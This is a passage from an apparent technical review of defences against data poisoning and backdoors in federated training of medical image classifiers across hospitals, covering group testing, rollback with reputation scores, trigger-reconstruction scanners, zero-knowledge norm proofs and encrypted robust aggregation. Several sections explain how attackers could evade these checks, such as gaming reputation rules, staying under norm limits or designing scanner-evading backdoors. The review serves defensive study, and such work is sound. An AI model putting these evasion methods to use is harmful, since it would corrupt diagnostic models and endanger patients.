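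The researchers tried two rules for identifying corrupt participants. The count rule estimates how many participants are corrupt and removes that many of the most suspicious, while the threshold rule removes everyone above a certain level of suspicion. The table gives the percentage of melanomas that the final model misclassified as moles. The geometric median is a form of robust aggregation that works with masked updates but doesn't identify corrupt participants.

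| Corrupt participants | No defence | Geometric median | Count rule | Threshold rule | Known culprits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 23.3 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 22.7 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

Group testing clearly helped when five participants were corrupt. In the first row, the error fell by about ten points even though nobody was attacking, so the method must have removed honest participants. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that some participants' data were so unusual that they pushed the model towards certain answers. The undefended model did no worse with one corrupt participant than with none, so most of the improvement in the one-corrupt case probably also came from removing honest participants with unusual data. Removing unusual participants can also do harm. With five corrupt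 participants, the threshold rule reduced average accuracy across lesion types from 60.3% to 54.9%.

About 20% of the group tests on the skin images gave the wrong result in this attack. At that rate, all nine tests in the hospital grid would be right only 14% of the time. The tests also had an advantage that a real server might lack, since they measured accuracy on the very class under attack. (Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest that a server could monitor every class instead.)

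They did not test backdoors with triggers, which are much harder to catch this way. In the running example, the 250 poisoned images make up 1.25% of the data in hospital 8's column, five times their share of the whole. But if none of the validation images carries the trigger, that column's model is as accurate on them as the other models are, and hospital 8 passes. Hospital 8's groups might still form a separate cluster based on their weights. The server would then have to pick the clean cluster by comparing nearly equal scores, and it could easily pick the wrong one and flag the honest hospitals.

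### Undoing a bad round

The server can also leave the 20 hospitals in one group, check the combined model after each round and discard the round if the model has become worse. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) does this without a central set of test images. The server sends the current model to some of the participants, and each reports its loss, which measures the model's errors on that participant's data. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server goes back to the approved one.

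Everyone who trained in a discarded round has their reputation multiplied by 0.85. After a successful round, participants' reputations are multiplied by 1.2, up to 1. The server picks participants with low reputations less often, so an attacker should gradually disappear from training. The updates stay masked throughout.

Assumpcao and Villas tested the method with 12 participants and artificial data with 10 numbers per record and six classes. In each round, nine participants evaluated the model, and the six with the highest losses trained it. One attacker sent either random noise or its real update with the direction reversed. Accuracy collapsed under ordinary averaging, but the rollback method reached about 80%, roughly the same as with no attacker. A trimmed mean, which drops extreme values, did about as well, but it requires access to the individual updates. The attacker's reputation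 fell to around 0.05, while every honest participant's stayed at 0.85 or above.

A more patient attacker could probably get around these rules. One good round offsets the penalty for one bad round, because 0.85 × 1.2 is slightly more than 1, so someone who spoils only every second round would have the same reputation as an honest participant. The server also approves every round if the loss rises by 20% each time, even though the loss doubles in four rounds. An attacker can also lie about its loss. If eight hospitals report 0.4 and the ninth falsely reports 1.4, the average is high enough to cancel a good round and penalise everyone who trained in it.

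Reputations only work if different hospitals train in different rounds, because if all 20 take part every time, they all receive the same penalties. The server therefore has to work with smaller groups, six in this experiment, and again receives sums over fewer hospitals.

Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work. Nineteen of the hospitals in the running example have no images with the trigger, so a backdoor would not raise their losses. The selection rule might even help the attacker, because the server gives priority to hospitals with high losses. Until the model has learned the backdoor, its predictions differ from many of the false labels at the corrupt hospital. This raises that hospital's loss, so the server would tend to pick it.

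### Searching the finished model for a trigger

An inspector who has the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear in a test image. The inspector needs only the model, which every hospital receives anyway, and no hospital's updates or training records. Neural Cleanse, a widely used program for this, takes each label in turn and looks for a pattern that makes the model give that label to any image. According to *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if one of the patterns differs from the others by more than a set amount.

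That rule does not suit the pneumonia classifier, which has only two labels, because neither of two patterns can be an outlier. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) instead counts any pattern that reliably changes the model's answer as a backdoor, however many labels there are, because attackers generally want a trigger that works at least 95% of the time. The program starts with a random pattern, such as a small patch, and stamps it on a few clean images. It then changes a pixel, the shape or the position and checks whether more images move towards the target label. It keeps changes that help and occasionally keeps one that does not, to avoid getting stuck.

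The inspector has to run the model but doesn't need to see its parameters. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a range of attacks. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the clean images can amount to less than 1% of the training set, which would be fewer than 1,000 radiographs in the running example. But the inspector must specify what kinds of trigger to look for, such as patches, blended images, colour filters or warping. A search for patches may well miss an old rib fracture used as a trigger.

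The largest trial of such methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the programme's most successful approach. In the five rounds on image classifiers, the best reconstruction method reached an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93 for ranking backdoored models above clean ones.

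Those are good scores for a contest in which many of the models have backdoors, but backdoors may be rare in hospitals. Suppose 1 model in 100 has one, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. It would raise about 11 false alarms for every real backdoor it found.

Some false alarms point to real faults. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. A chest classifier might similarly learn to rely on a text label that one hospital prints on its scans. Someone could exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, so it is worth finding even though it isn't evidence of sabotage. Other alarms are less useful. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), which used everyday photographs, the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the "airplane" class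 looked like an aeroplane.

Attackers can also design backdoors to evade scanners. In *BadBone* (2026), Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six backdoored models as clean, and a third scanner, MNTD, was likely to catch only some of them. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), reconstructing a trigger can fail if it is large, spread across the image or different for every image.

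Scanning a finished model also has a theoretical limit. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a valid digital signature. An inspector who can only run the model, without the secret key, has no practical way to find it. But planting this backdoor requires control over how the model is built, which a technician who alters 250 images does not have. Scanners may do better against the technician than against the attackers in these studies.

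Existing medical results address a slightly different problem. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies large medical image models that users adapt by training only a prompt, a short list of numbers attached to the names of the diagnoses. An earlier attack hid a backdoor in the prompt and succeeded more than 90% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The paper's defence trains a new prompt on a small clean dataset and pushes it away from the suspect one. On chest X-rays and tissue images, this weakened backdoors more consistently than blurring or compressing the input did. But the defence assumes that the rest of the model is clean. In the hospital example, training changes all 10 million parameters, so there is no separate prompt to replace.

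*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) covers backdoor detection on chest radiographs, but its inspector needs the full training set, which the hospitals cannot share.

A reconstructed trigger could make the grid more useful, although it does not identify the hospital it came from. If the server has kept the nine sums from an early round, it can stamp the trigger on its validation images and use them to test the sums again. The sums in hospital 8's row and column should then respond to the trigger more strongly than the rest. In later rounds the difference would probably fade, because every hospital starts from a shared model that already contains the backdoor. Xhemrishi and colleagues did not try this.

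### Who could supply the test images

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses about 1,000 unlabelled images that need not resemble the model's usual input, so it requires no patient scans, but *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) needs a small clean set of the same kind of images that the model was trained on. The choice of images can also affect repair. Reese and colleagues report on a method that corrects backdoored street-sign classifiers. After correction, the attack still succeeded 18% of the time with reference images of the right kind and 29% with other images.

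Group tests need labelled images that represent the hospitals' patients. Xhemrishi and colleagues had the complete dataset and drew their labelled images from it at random. Hospitals have no such common pool, and Assumpcao and Villas note that a public dataset that represents the participants well can be hard to find. Neither team says who would provide one for medical images.

A public collection of radiographs is the easiest choice of test data, but an attacker can download it too and see which kinds of patients it leaves out. A hospital outside the group could offer its own scans if it has permission to share them, though its patients and equipment may differ from the group's.

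The 20 hospitals could also contribute 50 images each to test the model, with the patients' consent. A random 50 from the corrupt hospital would include two or three poisoned images, and a backdoored model would score slightly higher by matching their false labels. Radiologists elsewhere could reread all 1,000 images and might notice the errors. But an insider who chooses which images to send would leave the poisoned ones out.

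The server cannot detect an attack on a type of case that is missing from its test set. Two of the lesion types in ISIC2019 each make up about 1% of the images, so a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a given one. An attack on that diagnosis would then have no effect on the score. Similarly, if the radiograph set contains no children, the server cannot detect an attack on children. It may also wrongly flag the children's hospital, because that hospital's update does little to help the model read adult chests and so lowers the scores of its row and column.

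## Proofs that a hidden update obeys a rule

With plain secure aggregation, a corrupt hospital can multiply its update by 20 without being detected. Input validation prevents this while keeping the update hidden. The hospitals agree on a public rule, usually a maximum size, and each sends a zero-knowledge proof with its masked update. The proof lets the server verify that the hidden update obeys the rule without learning anything else about it.

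### What a size limit does

The rule normally limits the L2 norm, which is the length of the update as a vector. To compute it, a hospital squares all 10 million numbers, adds the squares and takes the square root. Some systems instead limit the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value in the update.

Suppose an ordinary update has an L2 norm of 2. In an average over 20 equally weighted hospitals, it moves the shared model by 2/20 = 0.1. If hospital 8 multiplies its update by 20, the norm rises to 40 and the model moves by 40/20 = 2, which cancels the division by 20. Late in training, when the honest updates are small, the new shared model is almost exactly hospital 8's own model.

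If the rule limits each update's norm to T, no hospital can move the average by more than T/20. With T = 3, hospital 8 can move it by at most 0.15 per round, one and a half times as far as an ordinary hospital. But it can repeat this every round, and fourteen pushes of 0.15 in the same direction add up to 2.1, slightly more than the single big push, unless the honest updates undo some of them.

### Committing to a number without showing it

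A hospital could cheat by proving that a harmless list of numbers obeys the rule and then sending a different list. To prevent this, the hospital must first publish a commitment, which fixes its numbers without revealing them.

In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 2 and 3 and calculates modulo 23. To commit to a value v, the hospital picks a secret random number r and publishes 2^v × 3^r. For v = 2 and r = 4, this is 4 × 81 = 324, so the hospital publishes 2, the remainder when 324 is divided by 23.

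The server cannot work out v from that remainder, because v = 1 and r = 0 also give 2, and every other possible value of v fits with some r. With a modulus of 23, the hospital could therefore change its mind later and claim that its value was 1. Real systems calculate in groups whose size is a number of about 76 digits, where nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair that fits.

The server can also add values it cannot see. The commitment to v = 3 with r = 2 is 8 × 9 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3. Multiplying the two commitments gives 2 × 3 = 6, which is also the commitment to 2 + 3 = 5 with r = 4 + 2 = 6. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to combine commitments with secure aggregation. Each hospital's mask serves as the random number r, so the masked update is itself a commitment. When the server multiplies all the commitments together,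 it can remove the total of the masks and read the sum of the updates.

### One proof from commitment to acceptance

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a proof for the L2 norm that works on any list of whole numbers. For example, if an update is 3, −1 and 2 and the norm limit is 5, the squares add up to 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, which is below the allowed 5² = 25.

The hospital first writes the gap of 11 as the sum of four squares, which is possible for any non-negative whole number. Since 11 = 9 + 1 + 1 + 0, the hospital adds 3, 1, 1 and 0 to its list, and the seven squares now total exactly 25. If the hospital had multiplied its update by 20, the update's squares would total 5,600 and the gap would be −5,575, which can't be a sum of squares because squares are never negative.

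The hospital commits to this list, v. It also commits to a list d of seven random numbers and to two totals, t₁ = 2(v·d) and t₂ = d·d, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It then puts all the commitments through a hash function, which turns them into an unpredictable number c, called the challenge. The hospital cannot choose its list to suit the challenge, because changing the list would change the challenge too.

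The hospital then reveals the list w = v + c·d, in which the random numbers completely hide v, and the server checks that

w·w = 25 + c·t₁ + c²·t₂

If the squares in v total 25, this holds for every challenge. If they total anything else, it holds for at most two of the roughly 10⁷⁶ possible challenges. By multiplying the commitments, the server also checks that the hospital made w and the right-hand side from what it had committed to. (Ma and colleagues use two random lists, but the principle is the same.)

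These checks use modular arithmetic, so a hospital could cheat by using numbers large enough to make the total wrap around. With a modulus of 101, it could submit an update containing only the number 10, twice the limit, and add 5, 1, 0 and 0. The squares total 126, which wraps around to 25. The hospital must therefore also prove that its numbers are too small to wrap. The challenge generates 128 random combinations, each adding some entries, subtracting others and leaving out about half. The hospital obscures each result by adding a random number from a limited range, then reveals all 128. If any entry is large enough to cause wrapping, each result has at least an even chance of being visibly too large, so the probability that all 128 look normal is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸.

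Finally, the hospital proves that the encrypted update it sent for aggregation is the one it committed to. If every check passes, the server includes the update in the sum.

The hospital does not send the whole list w. A method called Bulletproofs compresses such proofs so that their size grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. According to Lycklama and colleagues' formula for L∞ limits, the range proof for 10 million 16-bit numbers would take about 2 kilobytes, far less than the commitments.

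### Sharing the check among several parties

*Prio* (2017) avoids most of this slow arithmetic by using several servers. Each participant splits its values into random-looking shares, one for each server. For example, 5 can become 62 and 44 modulo 101, and neither share alone reveals anything. The participant splits its proof the same way, and the servers check it together by exchanging a few hundred bytes. With five servers, Prio took 5.7 times as long as collecting the data without privacy, compared with 267 times for a similar system that used conventional zero-knowledge proofs.

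The values in an update stay secret as long as at least one server is honest, but a single dishonest server can let a bad update pass the check.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the extra servers with the participants. Each hospital would split its update and proof among the other 19, who check them, supervised by one server. Some checkers may lie, so the server uses an error-correcting code to recover the right answer from their replies. This works if fewer than a third of the participants are corrupt, which by the paper's formula means at most five hospitals in 20. The rule can be any public formula made of additions and multiplications. For instance, it could require an update to point in roughly the same direction as one computed from public radiographs.

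In a test with 100 participants, 10% of them malicious, a classifier for handwritten digits became as accurate as one trained without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. But the amount of data each participant sends grows quickly with the size of the model. At 7 bytes per number, a hospital training a model with 10 million parameters would send its 19 partners about 1.3 gigabytes of shares in every round, not counting the proof. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compress the updates to reduce this amount.

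The server must be able to remove a bad update, not just detect it. If it has to cancel the round every time someone cheats, a single corrupt hospital can stop training by cheating in every round.

RoFL went back to a single server and commitments. In 2023, ACORN made the proofs much smaller. It comes in two versions. ACORN-detect cancels the round when it finds cheating, while ACORN-robust identifies the cheaters and removes them, which takes additional rounds of messages. (*OLYMPIA* (2023) simulates ACORN but leaves out the proofs, so its running times do not show what validation costs.)

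### Armadillo's two layers

Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo to remove cheaters in three rounds of messages, no matter how many participants there are. In the outer layer, each participant encrypts its long update with a short key. In the inner layer, a committee adds up the keys, so the server can decrypt the sum of the updates but no single update.

A small example with a public multiplier of 37 shows how the layers work together. The first hospital has the update 2 and the key 5. It sends 37 × 5 + 100 × 2 + 1 = 386, where the 1 is a small random error. The second has the update 3, the key 8 and an error of −2, so it sends 37 × 8 + 100 × 3 − 2 = 594. The server adds these and gets 980. The committee tells it that the keys add up to 13, so it subtracts 37 × 13 = 481 and gets 499. It then divides by 100 and rounds to 5, the sum of the two updates. In the real system, a key of 256 numbers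 encrypts an update of thousands of numbers, so the committee handles very little data.

In the first round, participants send the server their encrypted updates, commitments and proofs, along with shares of their keys encrypted for the committee. The server drops anyone whose proof fails and forwards the remaining shares to the committee. In the second round, each committee member compares its shares with the senders' commitments and complains if one does not match. A complaint must include evidence that the server can check, so a corrupt member cannot get an honest participant removed. In the third round, each member adds up its shares from the remaining participants, and the server corrects any false totals and decrypts the sum of the updates.

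Ma and colleagues chose their main settings for at most 5% corrupt participants and at most 5% dropouts. In simulations, they allowed for up to 10% corrupt participants by enlarging the committee from 512 to 832 members. Privacy holds against a curious server that colludes with the corrupt participants, but not against one that breaks the protocol. They add that the privacy claimed for RoFL and ACORN-detect against a malicious server lacks a formal proof that covers input validation.

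One corrupt hospital in 20 is exactly 5%, but 20 hospitals cannot form a committee of 512. Shrinking the committee to 20 would not work, because the method packs all 256 numbers of a key into one set of shares and so needs more than 255 members. The hospitals could instead share each of the 256 numbers separately among themselves. Ma and colleagues reject that method for large groups because of the traffic, and they did not build or measure it. The traffic would be small for 20 hospitals.

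An Armadillo participant using one processor core of an Apple M4 computer needed 1.1 seconds for an update of about 1,000 numbers and sent 166 kilobytes. An update of about 16,000 numbers took 15 seconds and 660 kilobytes. In simulations with 1,000 participants, a complete aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. Most of the difference comes from waiting for slow devices in each round. Hospital servers with good connections would wait less, so Armadillo's advantage would probably be smaller.

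### Trust and cost compared

| System | Trust required | Response to cheating | Message rounds | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prio* | Several servers: one honest for privacy, all honest for correct checks | Rejects the submission | Not comparable | 5.7 times slower than no privacy |
| EIFFeL | One server, under a third of participants corrupt | Removes the update | 4 | 2.4 s per training round with 100 participants |
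| RoFL | One server | Flags a failed proof, cancels the round if masks do not match | 6 | 157 s and 75 MB per participant for 262,000 numbers |
| ACORN-robust | One server that follows the protocol | Removes the update | 9–13 for 500–2,000 participants | About 9 s per participant for 16,000 numbers (estimate) |
| Armadillo | One server that follows the protocol, a large committee | Removes the update | 3 | 15 s and 660 KB per participant for 16,000 numbers |

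The timings come from different computers and models, so they are only roughly comparable. Ma and colleagues estimated the ACORN-robust figure by counting operations, because nobody had implemented the protocol.

These tests all involved far fewer than 10 million parameters. If RoFL's computing time and data transfer grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each hospital would need about 1.7 hours and 2.9 gigabytes per round at that size, compared with 26 megabytes for masking alone. Armadillo would need about two and a half hours on one core and at least 320 megabytes. Over 100 rounds, Armadillo would take more than ten days of computing on one core, although a hospital could spread the work over many cores. Ma and colleagues say that Armadillo is meant for small models.

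Lycklama and colleagues found that, for L∞ limits, the server can reduce the work by checking only a random sample of the numbers, which it picks after the hospital has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the numbers break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has about a 1 in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling cut the proof time for 262,000 numbers from 154 seconds to 9, but hardly affected the traffic. It does not work for L2 limits, because a single huge number can make the whole sum of squares wrap around.

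For L2 limits, the researchers trained the model through 40,000 adjustable numbers instead of 273,000. Accuracy on everyday photographs was 82%, compared with 86% under secure aggregation alone. Without this compression, the proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, because of rounding. A four-point loss could make a diagnostic model unacceptable, but the researchers did not test medical images.

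Using several servers would take much less computation. Lycklama and colleagues report from discussions with companies that organisations have struggled to set up servers that can be trusted not to collude, even when an outside non-profit runs one of them. A group of hospitals may find this easier than a phone company would, since a university and a public health agency could each run a server.

### Which attacks a norm limit stops

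Lycklama and colleagues tested norm limits on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, with 30 or 40 participants in each round. In the simplest attack, one participant multiplied its update by 30 or 100 in a single round. Without a limit, this planted a backdoor immediately. An L2 limit of 4 for the digits and 5 for the photographs prevented the backdoor, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it.

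The limit also stopped an attacker who took part in every round, as long as the target was a common kind of image. Without the limit, the model classified most 7s as 1s. With a suitable limit, the attack failed and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Even with the limit, the attack on the digits almost never succeeded when up to 6.6% of participants were corrupt, but it succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%.

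The limit did not prevent attacks that used rare images. The researchers tried to make the model read 7s written in the European style as 1s, and one airline's aircraft as trucks. With one attacker taking part in every round, the attack reached 50% success after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on the photographs. Few honest participants had such images, so their updates did little to correct the model. Adding a small pattern of pixels to common images had a similar effect, raising the attack's success by more than 85% on the digits and 25% on the photographs.

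The 250 radiographs in the running example carry such a mark. Hospital 8 trains on its 5,000 images as the protocol requires and produces an update of ordinary size, so its proof is valid in every round. The proof covers only the size of the numbers in the update and does not depend on whether the patients had pneumonia. In the experiments on rare images, attackers who only changed their training data were at least half as successful as those who manipulated the update directly.

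Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistent attacks unlikely among phones that the server picks at random, but random selection can't protect a group of 20 hospitals that all take part in every round. Tightening the limit enough to block a backdoor would probably also stop the model from learning a rare disease, because it learns both in the same way, from a few unusual examples at one or two hospitals.

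### Choosing the limit

If the limit on an update's norm is too high, an attacker can scale up its update; if it is too low, honest hospitals have to shrink theirs, which slows training. The right limit also changes during training because updates get smaller as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have participants report their norms each round and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. The server does not need to verify the reports, because the median stays reasonable as long as fewer than half of the participants lie. The server learns the norms, which the researchers consider a minor loss of privacy. In their tests, this rule stopped attacks on common images without slowing training.

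Real hospitals differ more than the example suggests. A hospital with 20,000 images may take four times as many training steps in a round as one with 5,000, and its update will usually be larger. The group could give every hospital the same number of steps, or set a separate size limit for each hospital's updates. But if it bases each limit on updates from earlier rounds, a corrupt hospital can raise its own limit by sending large updates from the start.

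If updates are limited to size T and weighted by record count, a hospital that supplies 10% of the records can move the model by up to T/10, twice as much as one that supplies 5%. If hospitals apply their own weights before masking, a corrupt one could claim more records than it has. The group should publish fixed weights and apply the limit to each update after weighting.

An honest but unusual hospital, such as the children's hospital, may have to shrink its update. If the update's norm is 6 and the limit is 3, the hospital's software halves the update before sending it, so its patients count for half as much in that round. The proof then passes, and nobody sees that the limit has made the model slower to learn about children.

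### Does a failed proof count as detection?

A failed norm proof identifies the sender. In RoFL, the server discards the update and marks the participant as corrupt. Anyone who has the proof and the commitments can repeat the check, which gives the accused hospital some protection against a false charge.

A failed check shows that the hospital did not follow the protocol, but not why. Software that works correctly shrinks an oversized update automatically, so an honest hospital should almost never fail. When a hospital does fail, an outdated program or a wrong setting is at least as likely a cause as sabotage, so the group should look at the software before accusing anyone.

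RoFL cannot always identify which participant cheated. If a participant uses inconsistent masks, the server can tell that the total does not match the commitments, but not whose masks are wrong. It then cancels the round and tries again with other participants, which is much harder with 20 hospitals than with thousands of phones.

A competent attacker would rarely fail a norm proof, because the rule is public and hospital 8 can measure its own update and shrink it to just under the limit before sending it. The server would then catch only careless attackers, though the limit would still hold the others to T/20 per round.

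## Filtering outliers while the updates stay encrypted

A norm limit tests each update on its own, so hospital 8 passes as long as its update has an ordinary size. Robust aggregation instead compares the updates with one another, or with one that the server trusts, and reduces the influence of those that look different. The comparison normally requires the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Cryptographers have found several ways to compare hidden updates, with very different drawbacks. None of them solves the other problem with filtering outliers, which is that an unusual hospital may be honest.

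### Four ways to discount an outlier

Suppose five hospitals each send an update with a single parameter, and the values are 3, 5, 6, 9 and 40. The ordinary average is 12.6, which is not close to any of them.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which is 6 here. For a model with 10 million parameters, the server takes 10 million medians, and the middle value may come from a different hospital each time.

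The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of corrupt hospitals the group wants to withstand. With f = 1, the result is (5 + 6 + 9)/3, or about 6.7.

Krum compares whole updates. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, defines it by a score for each of the n hospitals:

score(i) = sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δₖ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates Δₖ nearest to Δᵢ

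The bars stand for the L2 norm, so each term is a squared distance. With five hospitals and f = 1, each update's score uses its two nearest neighbours. The update of 5 has a score of 1² + 2² = 5, and the update of 40 has a score of 31² + 34² = 2,117. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, the 5, and discards the others. A variant, Multi-Krum, usually averages the n − f updates with the lowest scores. Both need at least 2f + 3 hospitals, so four hospitals are too few even for f = 1.

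FLTrust brings in an outside reference. The server trains the current model on a small set of images of its own, perhaps 100, and obtains a reference update Δ₀. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, give the trust score as

trustᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ), where cos θᵢ = (Δᵢ · Δ₀) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δ₀‖)

Here θᵢ is the angle between hospital i's update and the reference. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server scales all updates to the same length and averages them, weighted by trust.

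### Why sorting hidden numbers is slow

Adding hidden numbers is easy. Suppose 5 is split into the shares 62 and 44 modulo 101, and 9 into 30 and 80. One server adds 62 and 30 to get 92, and the other adds 44 and 80 to get 23 modulo 101. The two results add up to 14 modulo 101, which is the sum of 5 and 9.

However, the shares do not show which number is larger. The first server holds 62 for the 5 and 30 for the 9. To compare the two numbers, the servers have to convert them into shares of binary digits and work through those digits together. An ordinary program would stop at the first digit that differs, but a private computation has to continue to the end every time. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) points out that stopping early would reveal where the numbers diverge. Sorting has the same problem, since a program that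 swaps two values only when they are out of order reveals their order.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers, but comparing two of them takes a long chain of multiplications. The server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the result becomes unreadable. *Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets that limit at three by default, which is far too few for sorting.

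*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) notes that when the server can see the updates, the median and the trimmed mean take less computation than Krum, which has to measure the distance between every pair of updates. Encryption probably reverses this order, because it slows comparisons more than multiplications. Comparing 20 values pair by pair takes 190 comparisons, and the median needs this for each of 10 million parameters, which adds up to as many as 1.9 billion comparisons per round. Better sorting methods need about half as many. Krum needs 1.9 billion multiplications to compute its 190 distances, but then only about 3,400 comparisons to rank them. FLTrust needs 20 comparisons, one for each hospital's cosine.

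### Sharing each update among the hospitals

The systems BREA and ByzSecAgg run Krum on secret shares. Each hospital splits its update among all the hospitals, and they compute the distances on the shares. A group of colluding hospitals below a set size cannot reconstruct anyone's update. The server assembles the 190 distances and ranks the hospitals in plaintext, which avoids secret comparisons, but Xia and colleagues report that the server learns every distance. BREA also leaks some further information because, unlike ByzSecAgg, it does not refresh the randomness in the shares after multiplying them.

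A list of 190 distances may seem harmless next to 10 million parameters, but it can support membership inference. Suppose the server's operator has a patient's radiograph and wants to know whether a certain hospital trained on it. Two other hospitals collude with the operator. One sends an update of zeros and the other sends g, the gradient that the radiograph would produce. If u is the target hospital's update, the server learns ‖u‖² and ‖u − g‖², and can calculate

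cos(u, g) = (‖u‖² + ‖g‖² − ‖u − g‖²) / (2 ‖u‖ ‖g‖)

This measures how closely the patient's gradient matches the hospital's update. Raggio and colleagues used the same kind of measure in their attack on scans.

Xia and colleagues designed two schemes, ByITFL and LoByITFL, that leak no distances. They build on FLTrust, whose reference update is public. The hospitals can therefore compute each dot product with it by multiplying their shares by known numbers and adding, which is cheap. The rule max(0, cos θ) still contains a comparison, so the researchers replace it with a polynomial of the cosine x:

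h(x) = 0.469x³ + 0.566x² + 0.186x + 0.014

The polynomial stays close to zero for negative cosines and rises steeply for positive ones. The server must then divide the weighted sum of the updates by the total trust without learning either, so the hospitals multiply both by the same secret random number. For example, if the sum is 12, the total trust is 4 and the secret number is 7, the server sees 84 and 28, and 84/28 is 3, the same as 12/4.

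Even with unlimited computing power, the server learns nothing about any honest hospital's update beyond the combined update, which is what "perfect" means in the title. The server therefore never learns which hospitals received low trust scores. The schemes can limit the effect of a bad update, but they can identify the hospital that sent it only if that hospital cheats when scaling its update to the same length as the others.

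ByITFL works if n is at least 2b + 5t + e + 1, where n is the number of hospitals, b is the number that are corrupt, t the number that collude with the server and e the number that drop out. With 20 hospitals, one of them corrupt and no dropouts, the scheme tolerates three colluders. It generates too much traffic for the running example, however. The traffic grows with the cube of the number of hospitals, which suggests something like 80 billion numbers per hospital in every round.

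LoByITFL needs roughly 200 million and tolerates far more colluders, but it requires a trusted party to hand out random numbers before training starts. If that party kept copies, it could unmask every update. Both traffic figures come from formulas for the order of growth, so the true amounts could be several times larger or smaller. Xia and colleagues did not measure running times.

### Giving the key to a third party

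Hospitals avoid most of this traffic with homomorphic encryption. ShieldFL uses it to compare updates by cosine similarity. Lancelot uses it to run Krum, Multi-Krum and a version of the median that selects whole updates by distance. The Lancelot paper reports timings for medical images.

In Lancelot, each hospital encrypts its model and sends it to the server, which computes the distances without decrypting anything. The server sends the encrypted distances to a separate key centre, which decrypts and sorts them and returns an encrypted list of ones and zeros that marks the selected hospitals. The server multiplies each model by its one or zero and adds up the results, without knowing which models it has kept. The key centre decrypts the total and sends it to everyone.

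The server learns nothing, while the key centre learns the distances and the selection. The two must not collude, because the key centre could decrypt every model that the server passed on. Krum also gives everyone a single hospital's model, unblended with any other, so Multi-Krum is the better choice for privacy.

With 10 participants training ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, one round of Krum took 0.8 seconds unencrypted, 270 seconds with Lancelot and 6,040 seconds with a standard encryption library. Multi-Krum with 50 participants took 7,347 seconds with Lancelot on another medical dataset. Both Lancelot figures come to about 6 seconds per pair of participants. The network has about 11.2 million parameters. The paper's table lists 1.18 million for the chest X-ray run, but the equal times per pair suggest a misprint. Twenty hospitals form 190 pairs, so a round with 10 million parameters should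 take about 17 minutes, and 100 rounds a little over a day. Hospitals could accept that delay, though Jiang and colleagues used powerful graphics processors.

Encryption did little harm to the filtering. On three medical datasets, with a tenth of the participants flipping their labels, the filtering rules were about as accurate on encrypted updates as on unencrypted ones.

### Two servers or a sealed processor

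FLAME clusters the updates with an algorithm that looks for dense groups and does not need the number of groups in advance. Two servers can do this privately if each hospital splits its update between them, as in Prio, and the servers do not collude. If the servers publish the clusters, everyone learns which hospitals resemble each other. According to *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the clustering may split the honest updates into several groups, and the server then has no sure way to tell which group to trust.

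SEAR relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. The hospitals send encrypted updates, and the processor decrypts and filters them inside the sealed area, where it can sort numbers normally. This avoids relying on a second server run by an honest operator, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such processors by observing their timing and memory use, and an ordinary sorting program is vulnerable to this because its steps depend on the data.

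| System | Rule | Who must not collude | What leaks | Cost for 20 hospitals and 10 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | Krum | A group of hospitals above a set size | All distances, and a little more | Order of 200 million numbers sent per hospital |
| ByzSecAgg | Krum | A group of hospitals above a set size | All distances | Order of 200 million numbers, or fewer if hospitals split their updates into parts |
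| ByITFL | FLTrust | More than three hospitals with the server | Only the combined update | Order of 80 billion numbers |
| LoByITFL | FLTrust | The party that hands out the random numbers, with anyone | Only the combined update | Order of 200 million numbers |
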